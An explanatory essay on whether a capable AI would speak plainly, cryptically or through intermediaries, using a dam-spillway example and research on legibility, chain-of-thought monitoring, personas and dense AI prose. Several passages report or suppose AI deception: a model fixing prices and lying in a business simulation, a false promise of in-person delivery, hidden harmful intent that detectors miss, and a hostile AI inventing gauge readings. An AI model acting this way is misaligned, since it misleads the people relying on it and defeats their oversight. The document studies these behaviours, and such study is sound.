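# How a highly capable AI might talk to people: plainly, in riddles or through intermediaries

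## What it means for an AI to speak plainly, cryptically or through others

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that outperforms people at some task still has to communicate its conclusions if people are to act on them. It can state them plainly, with or without reasons. It can word them so obscurely that people have to work out the meaning. Or it can leave a person or another program to pass them on. Researchers in AI safety care about the choice because it affects how much people can understand, test and correct. Novelists also care because it is hard to make an AI seem strange if it talks like an ordinary person.

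Suppose a dam holds back a lake above a valley with farms and a campsite. For years, the operators' AI system has predicted how dams behave better than any engineer. On Tuesday it concludes that the operators must open the spillway gates by Friday. None of the engineers has noticed anything wrong. Opening the gates would flood the campsite and some of the fields, so the operators can't do it just as a precaution.

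As a bare instruction, the message reads: "Open all four spillway gates by noon on Friday."

With reasons, the message reads: "Open all four spillway gates by noon on Friday. Gauges 14 and 17 show that water pressure under the left end of the dam has risen for nine days although the lake has not, so water is probably carrying soil out of the foundation. Forecasters expect heavy rain on Saturday, and lowering the lake by three metres before then should bring the pressure back within the design limit."

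An AI speaking in riddles might say, "The left foot drinks while the lake stands still. Before the sky pays its debt, give the river its due." One engineer might take this as a warning about seepage and rain. Another might remember that the farmers downstream have a legal right to a minimum flow, and conclude that the river's "due" is the irrigation release.

In the last version the operators never see the system's own words. A consulting engineer or a second AI model reads the output and reports: "The system has concerns about seepage on the left side and favours lowering the lake before the weekend. We have reviewed the analysis and agree." Noon on Friday has become "before the weekend", and "must" has become "favours". The operators cannot tell whether the AI or the interpreter softened the message. Researchers already build systems roughly like this. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled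 Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes one in which a model finds a solution and a separate "translator" turns it into a form a weaker system can check.

### Legible, checkable, cryptic

A message is legible if its intended reader can follow it with reasonable effort. It is checkable if a person or a machine can test whether it is true, even without fully understanding it. Research papers often treat the two as one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility" for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check". It defines checkability by two conditions. Completeness means that a helpful system produces correct answers and the checker accepts them. Soundness means that the checker rejects every wrong answer, including those from a system of the same kind that is trying to fool it. Soundness is harder to meet, because a checker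 that approved everything would still accept every correct answer.

Either of these two ideas can occur without the other. Suppose the dam system adds, "If the gates had stayed shut in last spring's flood, the dam would have failed." That claim is easy to understand but hard to check, because nobody can rerun the flood. Engineers could simulate it, but that would test the simulation as much as the claim. How well a statement can be checked also depends on who is checking and how long they have. The bare instruction is easy to understand, but operators who have three days and were given no reasons can test almost nothing, short of leaving the gates shut and watching what happens.

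As an example of the reverse, suppose the gate controller has locked the operators out and the system sends them a forty-character code. The code means nothing to them, but they can test it in ten seconds.

In mathematics, an AI can write a proof that people can trust but not easily read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that a proof in Lean, a proof assistant, is computer code, and that a deliberately small program checks that each step follows the rules of logic. People can audit that program. For *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), a tool called AxiomProver proved the main theorem and verified it in Lean without human help. The mathematicians then had to digest the code and reconstruct the ideas before they could write a paper, because Lean code is written for a type-checker rather than a human reader.

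According to the polemic *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a machine-verified proof that no human can read conveys a single bit, verified or not. That bit is more useful than the polemic suggests, at least for the dam, because operators who had a trustworthy yes or no by Thursday night could act on it. Kirchner and colleagues hold that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. But someone who wants to know why a theorem is true needs more than a yes or no. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on pure mathematics, treats establishing a result and understanding why it holds as distinct achievements, and an unreadable proof supplies only the first.

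A formal check also covers only the statement and definitions it is given. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that mistakenly lets the numbers be zero. It could then produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A similar error occurred in a 2026 experiment described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, where Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, with no real proof behind them. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, so these must be legible, though reading them is much less work than reading the proof.

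The text people read can also differ from the code the machine checks. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which a user shows ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The user asks for this argument in Lean, and the model returns a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the code compiles even though the written argument is wrong.

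Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the readable paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem uses five. The Lean code establishes that the main theorem holds, but not that each step of the prose is correct, and the researchers take no position on whether it is. The dam's reasoned message could likewise rest on a sound calculation but misstate a step in the few sentences that the operators read.

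The wording of a cryptic message forces the reader to guess among several meanings. A Lean file can be illegible to most people without being cryptic, because it has one exact meaning. The riddle about the left foot is cryptic even though its words are easy, because it has at least two meanings. The operators have to pick one before they can test the riddle, and then they are testing their own reading.

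### Training and the chain of thought

Today's conversational AI systems run on language models. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it human writing. This requires more than familiarity with common phrases. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs some grasp of how multiplication works to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28.

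The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main ways in which further training then adjusts the model. Developers reward the kinds of answer that people prefer, or they reward answers that pass a test of correctness, a method that suits mathematics and programming. Prediction and human feedback both keep the model close to the way people write, but a model can pass a test of correctness however it words its working.

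That working is the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working out an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and tries to account for the darkness by saying the cube is dropped into coffee. A model with one checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and settles on a coffee bean.

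Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe this text as working memory. In the transformer, the design nearly all leading models use, information can travel from later layers of processing back to earlier ones only through the text the model has already written. A long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, which people can read by default. The text may still be incomplete, because other relevant reasoning may stay in the model's internal numbers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility and coverage separately, because a person may be able to follow every line of a chain of thought that leaves out an important step.

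The explanation that a model gives its user raises a similar worry. An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer, but an unfaithful explanation can still be convincing. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) avoids this problem by having people check the claim rather than the model's inner workings. In the paper's example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J. That is weak protection when there is a single conflict among many entries, since with 200 requirements, fifty random checks would miss it about three times in four. But the guarantee holds whatever happened inside the model. In the same way, the dam operators can read gauges 14 and 17 even if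 the AI reached its conclusion by a route it never mentioned.

### Being alien, seeming alien and deserving trust

An alien intelligence is a capable mind whose concepts or ways of reasoning differ greatly from human ones. What happens inside the dam system determines whether it is one, though how alien it seems depends partly on its audience and the style of its messages. Whether people should trust it depends instead on how often and how badly it goes wrong, and on whether anyone would notice in time.

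Marks and colleagues list three common pictures of an AI assistant: a rigid program, an alien creature and something like a digital human. They propose distinguishing the language model, which resembles an author, from the assistant that people talk to, which resembles a character the author is writing. They think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the character but much riskier to attribute them to the model, and they leave open whether the model also has aims of its own. At one extreme it would be a masked monster that plays the assistant for inscrutable reasons, and at the other a simulation engine with no aims, though either could send the dam operators the same courteous message.

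So an alien system could sound ordinary. One contributor to *Writing a Super Intelligent AI*, a thread on a writers' forum, argues that any real superintelligence could sound human whenever that served its goal. It is even easier to make an ordinary system sound alien. A twenty-line program with no intelligence could shuffle words like "lake", "sky" and "debt" into verses as strange as the dam riddle.

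A human manner is no better as a guide to reliability. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model, from their employer Anthropic, that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The message sounded very human, but it was false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally of overreliance, in which people accept wrong answers because they are fluent and confident. The dam system, by contrast, might be thoroughly alien and have a ten-year record of correct forecasts. That record would be a good reason to take Tuesday's message seriously, but a much weaker reason to let the system plan the evacuation of the valley, which it has never done.

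### What oversight requires

Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. An operator with a working gate switch and only the bare instruction has the power but lacks the knowledge. If instead the AI moved the gates itself while the operator read a clear analysis, the operator would be a mere observer, which the paper rules out as insufficient. It also rules out "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work.

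People may separate power from knowledge less clearly in their own minds than in theory. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), some participants oversaw a drone without meaningful choice about what happened to it. They reported feeling less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than participants who had a choice, though this doesn't show that they actually knew less.

Clear wording mainly affects what people know, but they also need control over what an AI does. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates auditability, whether people can reconstruct what an AI agent did, from legibility, whether they can understand it. It also calls for interruptibility, meaning that operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. At the dam, they could close the gates again but could not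 put the water back, which is a reason to want the argument before Friday. People who face many confirmation prompts start to approve them without looking. The report favours relaxing approval requirements, but only as an agent demonstrates reliability.

European Union law will require some of this. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can interrupt them and disregard or override their output. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, recent amendments moved the date for high-risk obligations from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and to August 2028 for another.

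### The case for each kind of speech

Plain speech serves oversight better than riddles do, because operators can act on a plain message or argue with it. If an AI tells them to open all four gates at noon, they can ask why all four, why noon, and what happens if the campers aren't out by then. But plain speech can also lead people to assume too much. When a colleague tells the operators to open the gates, they assume she has thought about the campsite. They may assume the same of an AI that gives the same instruction, even though it may not have thought about the campsite at all.

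A riddle would remind the operators each time that they were not dealing with an engineer like themselves, and they might look harder before acting. But it could also leave them still arguing on Thursday night over whether "give the river its due" means the spillway gates or the irrigation release.

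## Why a capable AI would speak in human terms

An AI built like today's assistants would almost certainly write to the dam operators in ordinary English unless someone deliberately prevented it. People wrote the text it learned from and rated its answers. It would also have practical reasons to be clear, and its developer has probably told it to be.

### A character learned from human text

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, has to predict what many different people would say and do. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A model can't continue that story well without keeping track of the fact that David wants the job and Linda doesn't know it. By the end of pretraining, the model can write as many different characters, and nearly all of them talk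 like people because people wrote the text it learned from.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how a language model becomes a chatbot. Someone puts a short script before the conversation, with a description of a helpful assistant and a few sample exchanges, and the model predicts what that assistant would reply. Many characters may fit the conversation so far, and the model doesn't settle on one, though the range narrows as the conversation goes on. Similarly, suppose a user plays twenty questions with the model and asks it to think of an object. The model never picks one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model sometimes names a different object.

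Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a product, narrows the range much more. On the account that Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. If developers reward reply y to message x, characters who would have replied that way become more likely:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

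Suppose that before post-training, a model is four times as likely to answer its operators in the voice of a clear-spoken engineer as in the voice of a riddling oracle. Raters then reward a plain reply that the engineer would give 90% of the time and the oracle 20% of the time. If training simply updated the odds after each rewarded reply, they would rise to 18 to 1 after one such reply and about 365 to 1 after three. Real training adjusts billions of internal numbers and doesn't calculate odds like this, and Marks and colleagues think it somewhat too strong to treat post-training as nothing but this kind of updating. But the example shows how a modest preference among raters could make riddles rare. The model can still answer as the oracle when a user asks for a riddle.

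If this account is right, the characters should exist before post-training starts, and there is decent evidence that they do. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in copies of a fairly small model, OLMo-3, saved at different points in its pretraining. They had each copy write with and without each trait, averaged the model's internal numbers over each set of texts, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the model's internal numbers while it wrote something else made the trait stronger. The method first worked on a copy that had completed only 0.22% of its training, although humour barely emerged even by the end of pretraining. Differences taken from early copies also worked on the finished assistant, so post-training had not built these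 traits from scratch. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that base models encode emotion as readably as post-trained ones do.

A model won't necessarily use a suitable character just because one is available. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to instil good values in the assistant character from the start of pretraining. When pretraining ended, the model trained this way scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

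AI models sometimes act like humans in ways no developer would have asked for. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes seemed to panic while playing Pokémon and reasoned worse when it did. In their shorter summary, they admit that they wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

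This explains why an AI would sound like a person, but not why it would speak clearly, since people also wrote prophecies, insurance policies and confusing instruction manuals. Much of the pressure to be clear comes from human raters. A rater who can't make sense of the dam riddle will prefer the version that mentions the gauges. Training that rewards only correct results doesn't favor clear wording in this way.

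The account also leaves open how much of the system the character explains. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a dialogue agent has no true voice behind its characters, but they were writing about base models, and post-training seems to add something. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would work out a dice probability, and if it landed tails, Claude would help poison a city's water. Claude continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In experiments of this kind, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability near 50%. Claude was writing the user's lines, yet the assistant's preferences affected them. Those preferences may have spread to everything the model writes, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own.

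A system could even pursue an aim that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to keep users engaged. It learns to switch to a livelier character when it estimates that the user is getting bored. Each character is sincere and sounds human, but none would admit to the goal the switching serves, because none has it.

They also expect that AIs may become less like characters if developers train them on very unfamiliar work, such as work with industrial sensors. If the dam system learned mostly from pressure readings and only a little from text, the persona account describes the part that writes the message but is much less useful to the operators for understanding the part that made the forecast.

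### Fitting words to a listener

Training can lead an AI to speak plain English, but *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) attributes part of the explanation to the conversation itself. It argues that characters emerge as the user and the model each predict the other and try to be predictable in return. Philosophers and psychologists had studied that kind of mutual prediction between people for decades.

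Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners assume speakers are following a cooperative principle, contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under his maxims, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and should not say what they believe is false or lack enough evidence for. They should also be relevant, clear, brief and orderly.

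Grice knew that people break these maxims all the time. He was interested in how listeners use them to infer more than the words state. When the dam message says to open all four gates by noon on Friday, the operators conclude that three gates wouldn't be enough and that Saturday morning would be too late. If the system wrote "four" only because it never considered three, the operators would be misled, even though opening four gates was safe. So a good speaker has to predict what listeners will infer, as well as whether they will understand the sentence.

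Speaking in human terms depends on common ground, the psychologist Herbert Clark's term for the knowledge that people share and know they share. In a 1987 experiment, Ellen Isaacs and Clark had pairs of people arrange pictures of New York landmarks by talking about them without seeing each other. Only some of the participants knew the city. The partners quickly worked out how much each other knew and adjusted how they referred to the buildings, for instance by using a name or describing the picture.

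The dam system has to make the same kind of judgement. The operators know where gauge 14 is, but the mayor of the nearest village needs to be told that water may be washing away the ground under the dam. An AI that has learned from the engineering literature shares much of what any engineer knows, but it may not know what this particular crew takes for granted. For example, the crew might ignore any warning that relies on gauge 14, which they call "the liar" because it jammed in 2019. An AI that had read the maintenance log would mention gauge 17 first and explain how it knew that gauge 14 was working again.

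Clark and Susan Brennan added in 1991 that speakers look for evidence that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Air traffic controllers, for example, have pilots read instructions back to them. The dam system could likewise ask the operators to repeat which gates they will open and when.

According to the relevance theory Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out in *Relevance* (1986), a message is more relevant the more it improves what the listener knows, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. The bare instruction to open the gates has nine words and takes almost no effort, but it doesn't help the operators decide whether to obey. The longer message has 68 words and gives them reasons they can act on. The riddle has only 20 words but could take them until Thursday night to work out.

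On this theory, listeners also presume that a message is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to produce. They can blame a poor speaker's obscurity on lack of ability, but that explanation becomes less plausible as the speaker becomes more capable. If operators know that the system can write the 68-word version and it sends the riddle, they should ask why it chose not to write plainly.

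In all three accounts, a speaker does well by predicting the listener, so a mind that is better at predicting people should be better at talking to them. This applies to a system that is more capable in general, but not to one that is brilliant only at dams. Experts in a subject are often hard to follow. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, people tapped out the rhythm of famous songs and expected listeners to recognise about half of them. Listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and had trouble imagining what the taps sounded like without it. A dam model that understood only water and soil might well make the same mistake. Predicting listeners is itself a skill, and language models practise it constantly when they learn to predict how people reply to one another.

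### Being understood is useful

Grice assumed that speaker and listener share some purpose. An AI would have a reason to speak clearly even without a shared purpose, because almost any aim that depends on human action is easier to achieve if people understand what to do. If the dam system can't move the gates itself, it needs the operators to understand which gates to open and when, whatever its goal for the water. The same is true of an AI that seeks money, votes, computer time or a spare part.

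An AI with hostile aims would also need people to understand it. A system that wanted to flood the valley for no good reason could send the same message about gauges 14 and 17 with invented readings in it. It would want the operators to understand the instruction but be wrong about the motive. Marks and colleagues describe a smaller-scale example from a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs, and neither would have worked if the other side hadn't understood it.

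An AI can also sound friendly while it has a hidden instruction that readers can't detect. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a small language model that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but had no opportunity to do so and should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday questions, such as what to do when a cashier hands over $20 too much change. Amram removed any answers that looked suspicious and asked the same model to tell the rest from an ordinary assistant's answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.36 on batches of thirty answers, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

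A different method did find a trace. Amram measured the probability the base model assigned to each answer after a description of a secretly harmful assistant, then after a description of an ordinary one. The difference, added up over thirty answers, scored 0.94. That score is impressive, but somebody has to guess the hidden intention before they can test for it. The model in the experiment was also only playing a role Amram had given it, and its answers were harmless. A capable system with real hostile aims might leave a different trace, or none. The dam operators have one message and no access to the model's internal probabilities, so a courteous tone gives them little reason to rule out hostile aims.

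A dishonest speaker does face one limit, which is that people have to believe the message as well as understand it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how tight that limit is in a 1982 model. Suppose the lake needs lowering by somewhere between 0 and 10 metres, with every amount equally likely. Only the AI knows the right figure, and the operators can't check it. The operators want to lower the lake by exactly that much. The AI always wants to lower it somewhat further, and the operators know this. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the level it wants. If b is the extra amount the AI wants, as a fraction of the 10 metres, then the AI can credibly send at most N different messages, where N is the largest whole number for which

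2N(N − 1)b < 1

If the AI wants an extra 10 centimetres, b is 0.01 and it can convey seven different levels. If it wants an extra metre, it can convey only two, "less than three metres" and "more than three metres". If it wants an extra 2.5 metres or more, the operators learn nothing from its messages, however precise the wording, because they know it would exaggerate.

An AI with its own goals gains a lot if people think it shares theirs, and talking like a sensible colleague is an easy way to give that impression. Fluent human speech is therefore no evidence of human values, since honest and dishonest systems both have a reason to use it.

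The argument from usefulness has exceptions. An AI that wanted the dam to fail might benefit from sending the riddle and leaving the operators to argue about its meaning until Saturday, and an AI that controlled the gates wouldn't need to tell anyone anything.

### What developers tell their models

Besides relying on training data and self-interest to produce clear speech, developers publish rules for how their models should behave and use them in training. OpenAI updated its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values in situations that their instructions don't cover.

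Two of the Spec's five values bear directly on speech, and a riddle about the river's due would do badly on both. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model that is honest and transparent tells the truth about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. One that facilitates human agency helps people understand their situation and decide for themselves what to do.

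OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default style in the February 2025 edition as warm, empathetic and helpful, with guidance on formatting for clarity. That edition also told the model not to pretend to be human or to have feelings, although it should answer a greeting naturally. The 2026 update drops much of the style guidance, and the case for clarity now rests more on what people need to make their own decisions. This seems a better foundation, since a model can follow every formatting rule and still leave out information a person needs.

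In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new text similar in practice to the old one. He welcomes a new section that requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown, to make its actions legible, and to flag its disagreements. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". At the dam, GPT should therefore tell the operators plainly that keeping the gates shut is a mistake, and leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz is less happy that OpenAI has removed or shortened passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, because he doesn't regard these as matters of style.

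Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character. It holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold each other to, ruling out even white lies. Claude should avoid being deliberately vague, though it may openly decline to answer. A business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know. The constitution also asks Claude to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight, because it works so fast and sometimes more skillfully than people.

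These rules distinguish speaking in human terms from passing for human. The dam system can explain seepage in the words an engineer would use without claiming to have walked along the dam that morning.

Neither document should be read as a description of what models do, but the persona account gives some reason to think that writing such things down can help. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without ever showing it Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. A document about how Claude speaks can work in the same way, as information about a character that the model will later play. The names in it might also matter a little. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Spec calls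 the model GPT where the old one called it "the assistant".

### Could a very different mind use our words?

All of this assumes that human language can express what the AI has to say. Ludwig Wittgenstein seems to deny something like this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953): "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this remark, he describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions but still can't understand its people. The lion's case looks similar. We might translate every sentence and still not see why anyone would say it, because we don't share the way of life that gives those sentences their point.

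A language model is in nearly the opposite position to the lion, because it has our words from the start but has never lived anything like our lives. When the dam system writes "unacceptable risk", the operators will read the phrase as they would from a colleague who might have to pull campers out of the water, but the system may attach it to any forecast above 2%. This misunderstanding is harder to notice than the one with the lion, so the operators should ask for the probability and exactly what it refers to.

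Donald Davidson argued against the idea of untranslatable thought in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). To treat sounds as speech, we have to match them with circumstances and work out what the speaker believes and means, which is already the beginning of translation. Suppose someone claimed that a machine's hum was a language, rich in true statements that no one could ever translate. If we couldn't even begin to translate it, we would have no more reason to call it speech than to call the noise of a spillway speech.

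Davidson argued that we don't understand what it would mean for something to be true but untranslatable. If he is right, we can't make sense of the suggestion that the hum is full of truths no one could translate. His argument draws on the logician Alfred Tarski. An adequate account of truth for a language has to yield, for every sentence in it, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white," where "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Davidson concluded that we can't understand what it is for sentences to be true without relying on translation.

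He also considered a chain of translators. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We would then have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnians properly when they seemed to tell us so. People who rely on one AI to report the thoughts of a more alien one are in much the same position.

Partial failures of translation are easier to understand. Davidson thought that we can make sense of a disagreement, or of an unfamiliar concept, only against a background of shared beliefs. The dam system and its operators share many beliefs, such as where the lake is, what rain does and which way water flows, so they can usually identify a word that they use differently.

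Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that this ties what exists too closely to what we could come to understand. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not grasp Maxwell's equations or the general theory of relativity, though both would be just as true of their world. Some other creature might likewise have thoughts that we could never understand. Nagel's point seems right, and Davidson's argument doesn't rule out such a creature. It does show that we couldn't identify such thoughts by listening. In Nagel's case the listener lacks the capacity to understand, so a more eloquent speaker wouldn't help.

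For an AI that already writes fluent English, the practical worry is that it has concepts we lack. Wolfram's 2015 essay *How Should We Talk to AIs?* gives an early example. His company had built a program to recognise about 10,000 kinds of everyday object. In training, the program also learned many distinctions between images that helped it tell things apart but had no name in any language. Wolfram expected AIs to accumulate more of these, and doubted that English could express them. He proposed that people and AIs communicate in a formal language and suggested his own company's product, while conceding that he might be favouring it because it was the tool he had.

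People can lack a name for something and still be able to express it. They coin words whenever they need them, though they can run short of time.

Suppose the dam has twenty gauges, each of which can read high or low, giving 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. Suppose also that the system has learned which patterns are safe and which are dangerous, and that no rule simpler than a full list separates them. The system could easily express this concept in English by listing every pattern and labeling it "safe" or "dangerous". But reading the list aloud at one pattern a second, day and night, would take about twelve days, and the message came on Tuesday and the gates have to open by noon on Friday. A dozen engineers could split the list and read it in about a day, but none of them would know the whole list.

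Most useful concepts about dams have a much shorter description than that, because water and soil follow regular laws. The harder cases are concepts that would take a good engineer a month to learn, which the system can't teach by Friday. But it can name the pattern, show the operators the 22 earlier occasions on which it appeared, and point out that the foundation was leaking in 19 of them. The operators wouldn't understand the concept, but they could look up the 22 cases on Wednesday morning.

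## When AI language becomes hard for people to read

The operators can look up those 22 cases only if they understand the message that lists them. A language model starts out writing ordinary English, but further training can make its English harder to follow if nothing rewards the model for being understood. Suppose the dam system had worded Tuesday's warning this way: "The pore pressure anomaly gauge 17 caught is eating Saturday's rain margin, so spillway it by Friday."

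Pore pressure is the pressure of water in soil. An engineer would probably get the point on a second reading, but the mayor might not. This has only one sensible meaning, so it isn't a riddle, but readers have to work to understand it.

### Dense prose

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) tested two hypotheses. The first was that recent models overuse features of language that make reading slow or difficult. The second was that post-training causes this by pushing models to pack more information into fewer words, which makes their language less like human language.

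The dam sentence has all the features measured in the study. It stacks three nouns in "pore pressure anomaly". It turns a noun into a verb in "spillway it", much as one model in the study wrote "calendar it". It uses "caught" for a gauge and "eating" for an anomaly, though these verbs normally need a living subject. It drops the "that" from "the anomaly that gauge 17 caught". This clause also separates "anomaly" from its verb, so the reader has to remember the noun until the verb arrives. Finally, it contains word pairs, such as "rain margin", that most readers have never seen.

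Nearly all of these save words. "Is eating Saturday's rain margin" is much shorter than "is using up the room we need in the lake for Saturday's rain". But leaving words out can make a sentence ambiguous. The old newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" could mean that the squad helped someone a dog had bitten, or that it helped a dog bite someone.

Clark and colleagues collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. Another AI model played the human user in the conversations and coding sessions. They compared these texts with film and television subtitles, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and 2,934 essays by American school students. All nine leading models used more rare word combinations than the human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs normally used for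 living things. In conversation, most of them also strung more nouns together, dropped "that" more often and left longer gaps between related words.

Part of this could come from the subject matter, because anyone describing a software bug will use odd combinations of words. To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues used a translation program to translate every sentence into Japanese and back. This roughly keeps the meaning but changes the wording, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model could have said the same thing without it. Most of the difficult features did become rarer.

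Translation programs favour common phrasing, so they would flatten almost any writer's prose to some extent. But text from the smaller and older models changed much less. The clearest comparison is within Olmo, a family of open models, where the effects grew from the base model to the version trained as an assistant, and again to the version trained to reason. The reasoning version's text differed from its paraphrases about as much as the frontier models' text did. Since all three versions share their pretraining, the later training probably caused the increase.

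The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of them the margins of error didn't overlap.

To test their explanation, Clark and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured records of events into English sentences. Almost every record had two correct sentences, one shorter than the other. Roughly speaking, training pushed the model to maximise

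score = correctness − λ × length − β × drift

where λ sets the penalty for long answers and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model's habits.

"The engineer said that the gates were open" and "The engineer said the gates were open" are both correct, so with β at zero their scores differ only by λ times one word. People are more likely to include "that" when the listener will find the next words hard to predict, but the formula has no term for the listener.

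With β at zero, any length penalty led the model to drop "that" more than 98% of the time. Without one, how often the model dropped it varied between training runs, anywhere from never to always. With β at 0.04, the model shifted towards the short form more gradually as the penalty rose. The change also spread to phrases that didn't appear in training, such as "sure that" and "so that". It spread much less to unrelated choices. Of the four that Clark and colleagues tested, only the choice between forms like "the dam's gates" and "the gates of the dam" changed, and only with β at zero.

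Dropping "that" is a much smaller change than writing "spillway it". The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model's grammar less human without anyone asking for it, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the same thing happens when frontier models are trained. Human raters are unlikely to be the cause, because earlier research found that they tend to reward longer answers. Training that rewards correct code and mathematics is a more likely cause.

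### Where readers get lost

Clark and colleagues counted features that earlier experiments had linked with difficult reading, but they didn't test any readers. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) studied what users did in more than 84,000 real conversations about money and health. American users had these conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025 and shared them voluntarily.

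The researchers looked for two signs of trouble. One was a user repeating an earlier request in similar words. A program scored the similarity of each pair of requests from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.72 or higher as repeats. For example, a pair scored at least 0.85 if the later request had at least two meaningful words and all of them had appeared in the earlier one. The other sign was a user complaining that an answer was confusing, such as "I don't get your answer". They trained a classifier to find these complaints.

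Short, simple answers were not a reliable remedy. In the conversations about money, each extra word in the average answer was associated with about 0.3% lower odds of a repeated request, which compounds to about 26% lower odds for an extra hundred words. A standard readability score, based on word and sentence length, showed no clear relationship with repeated requests.

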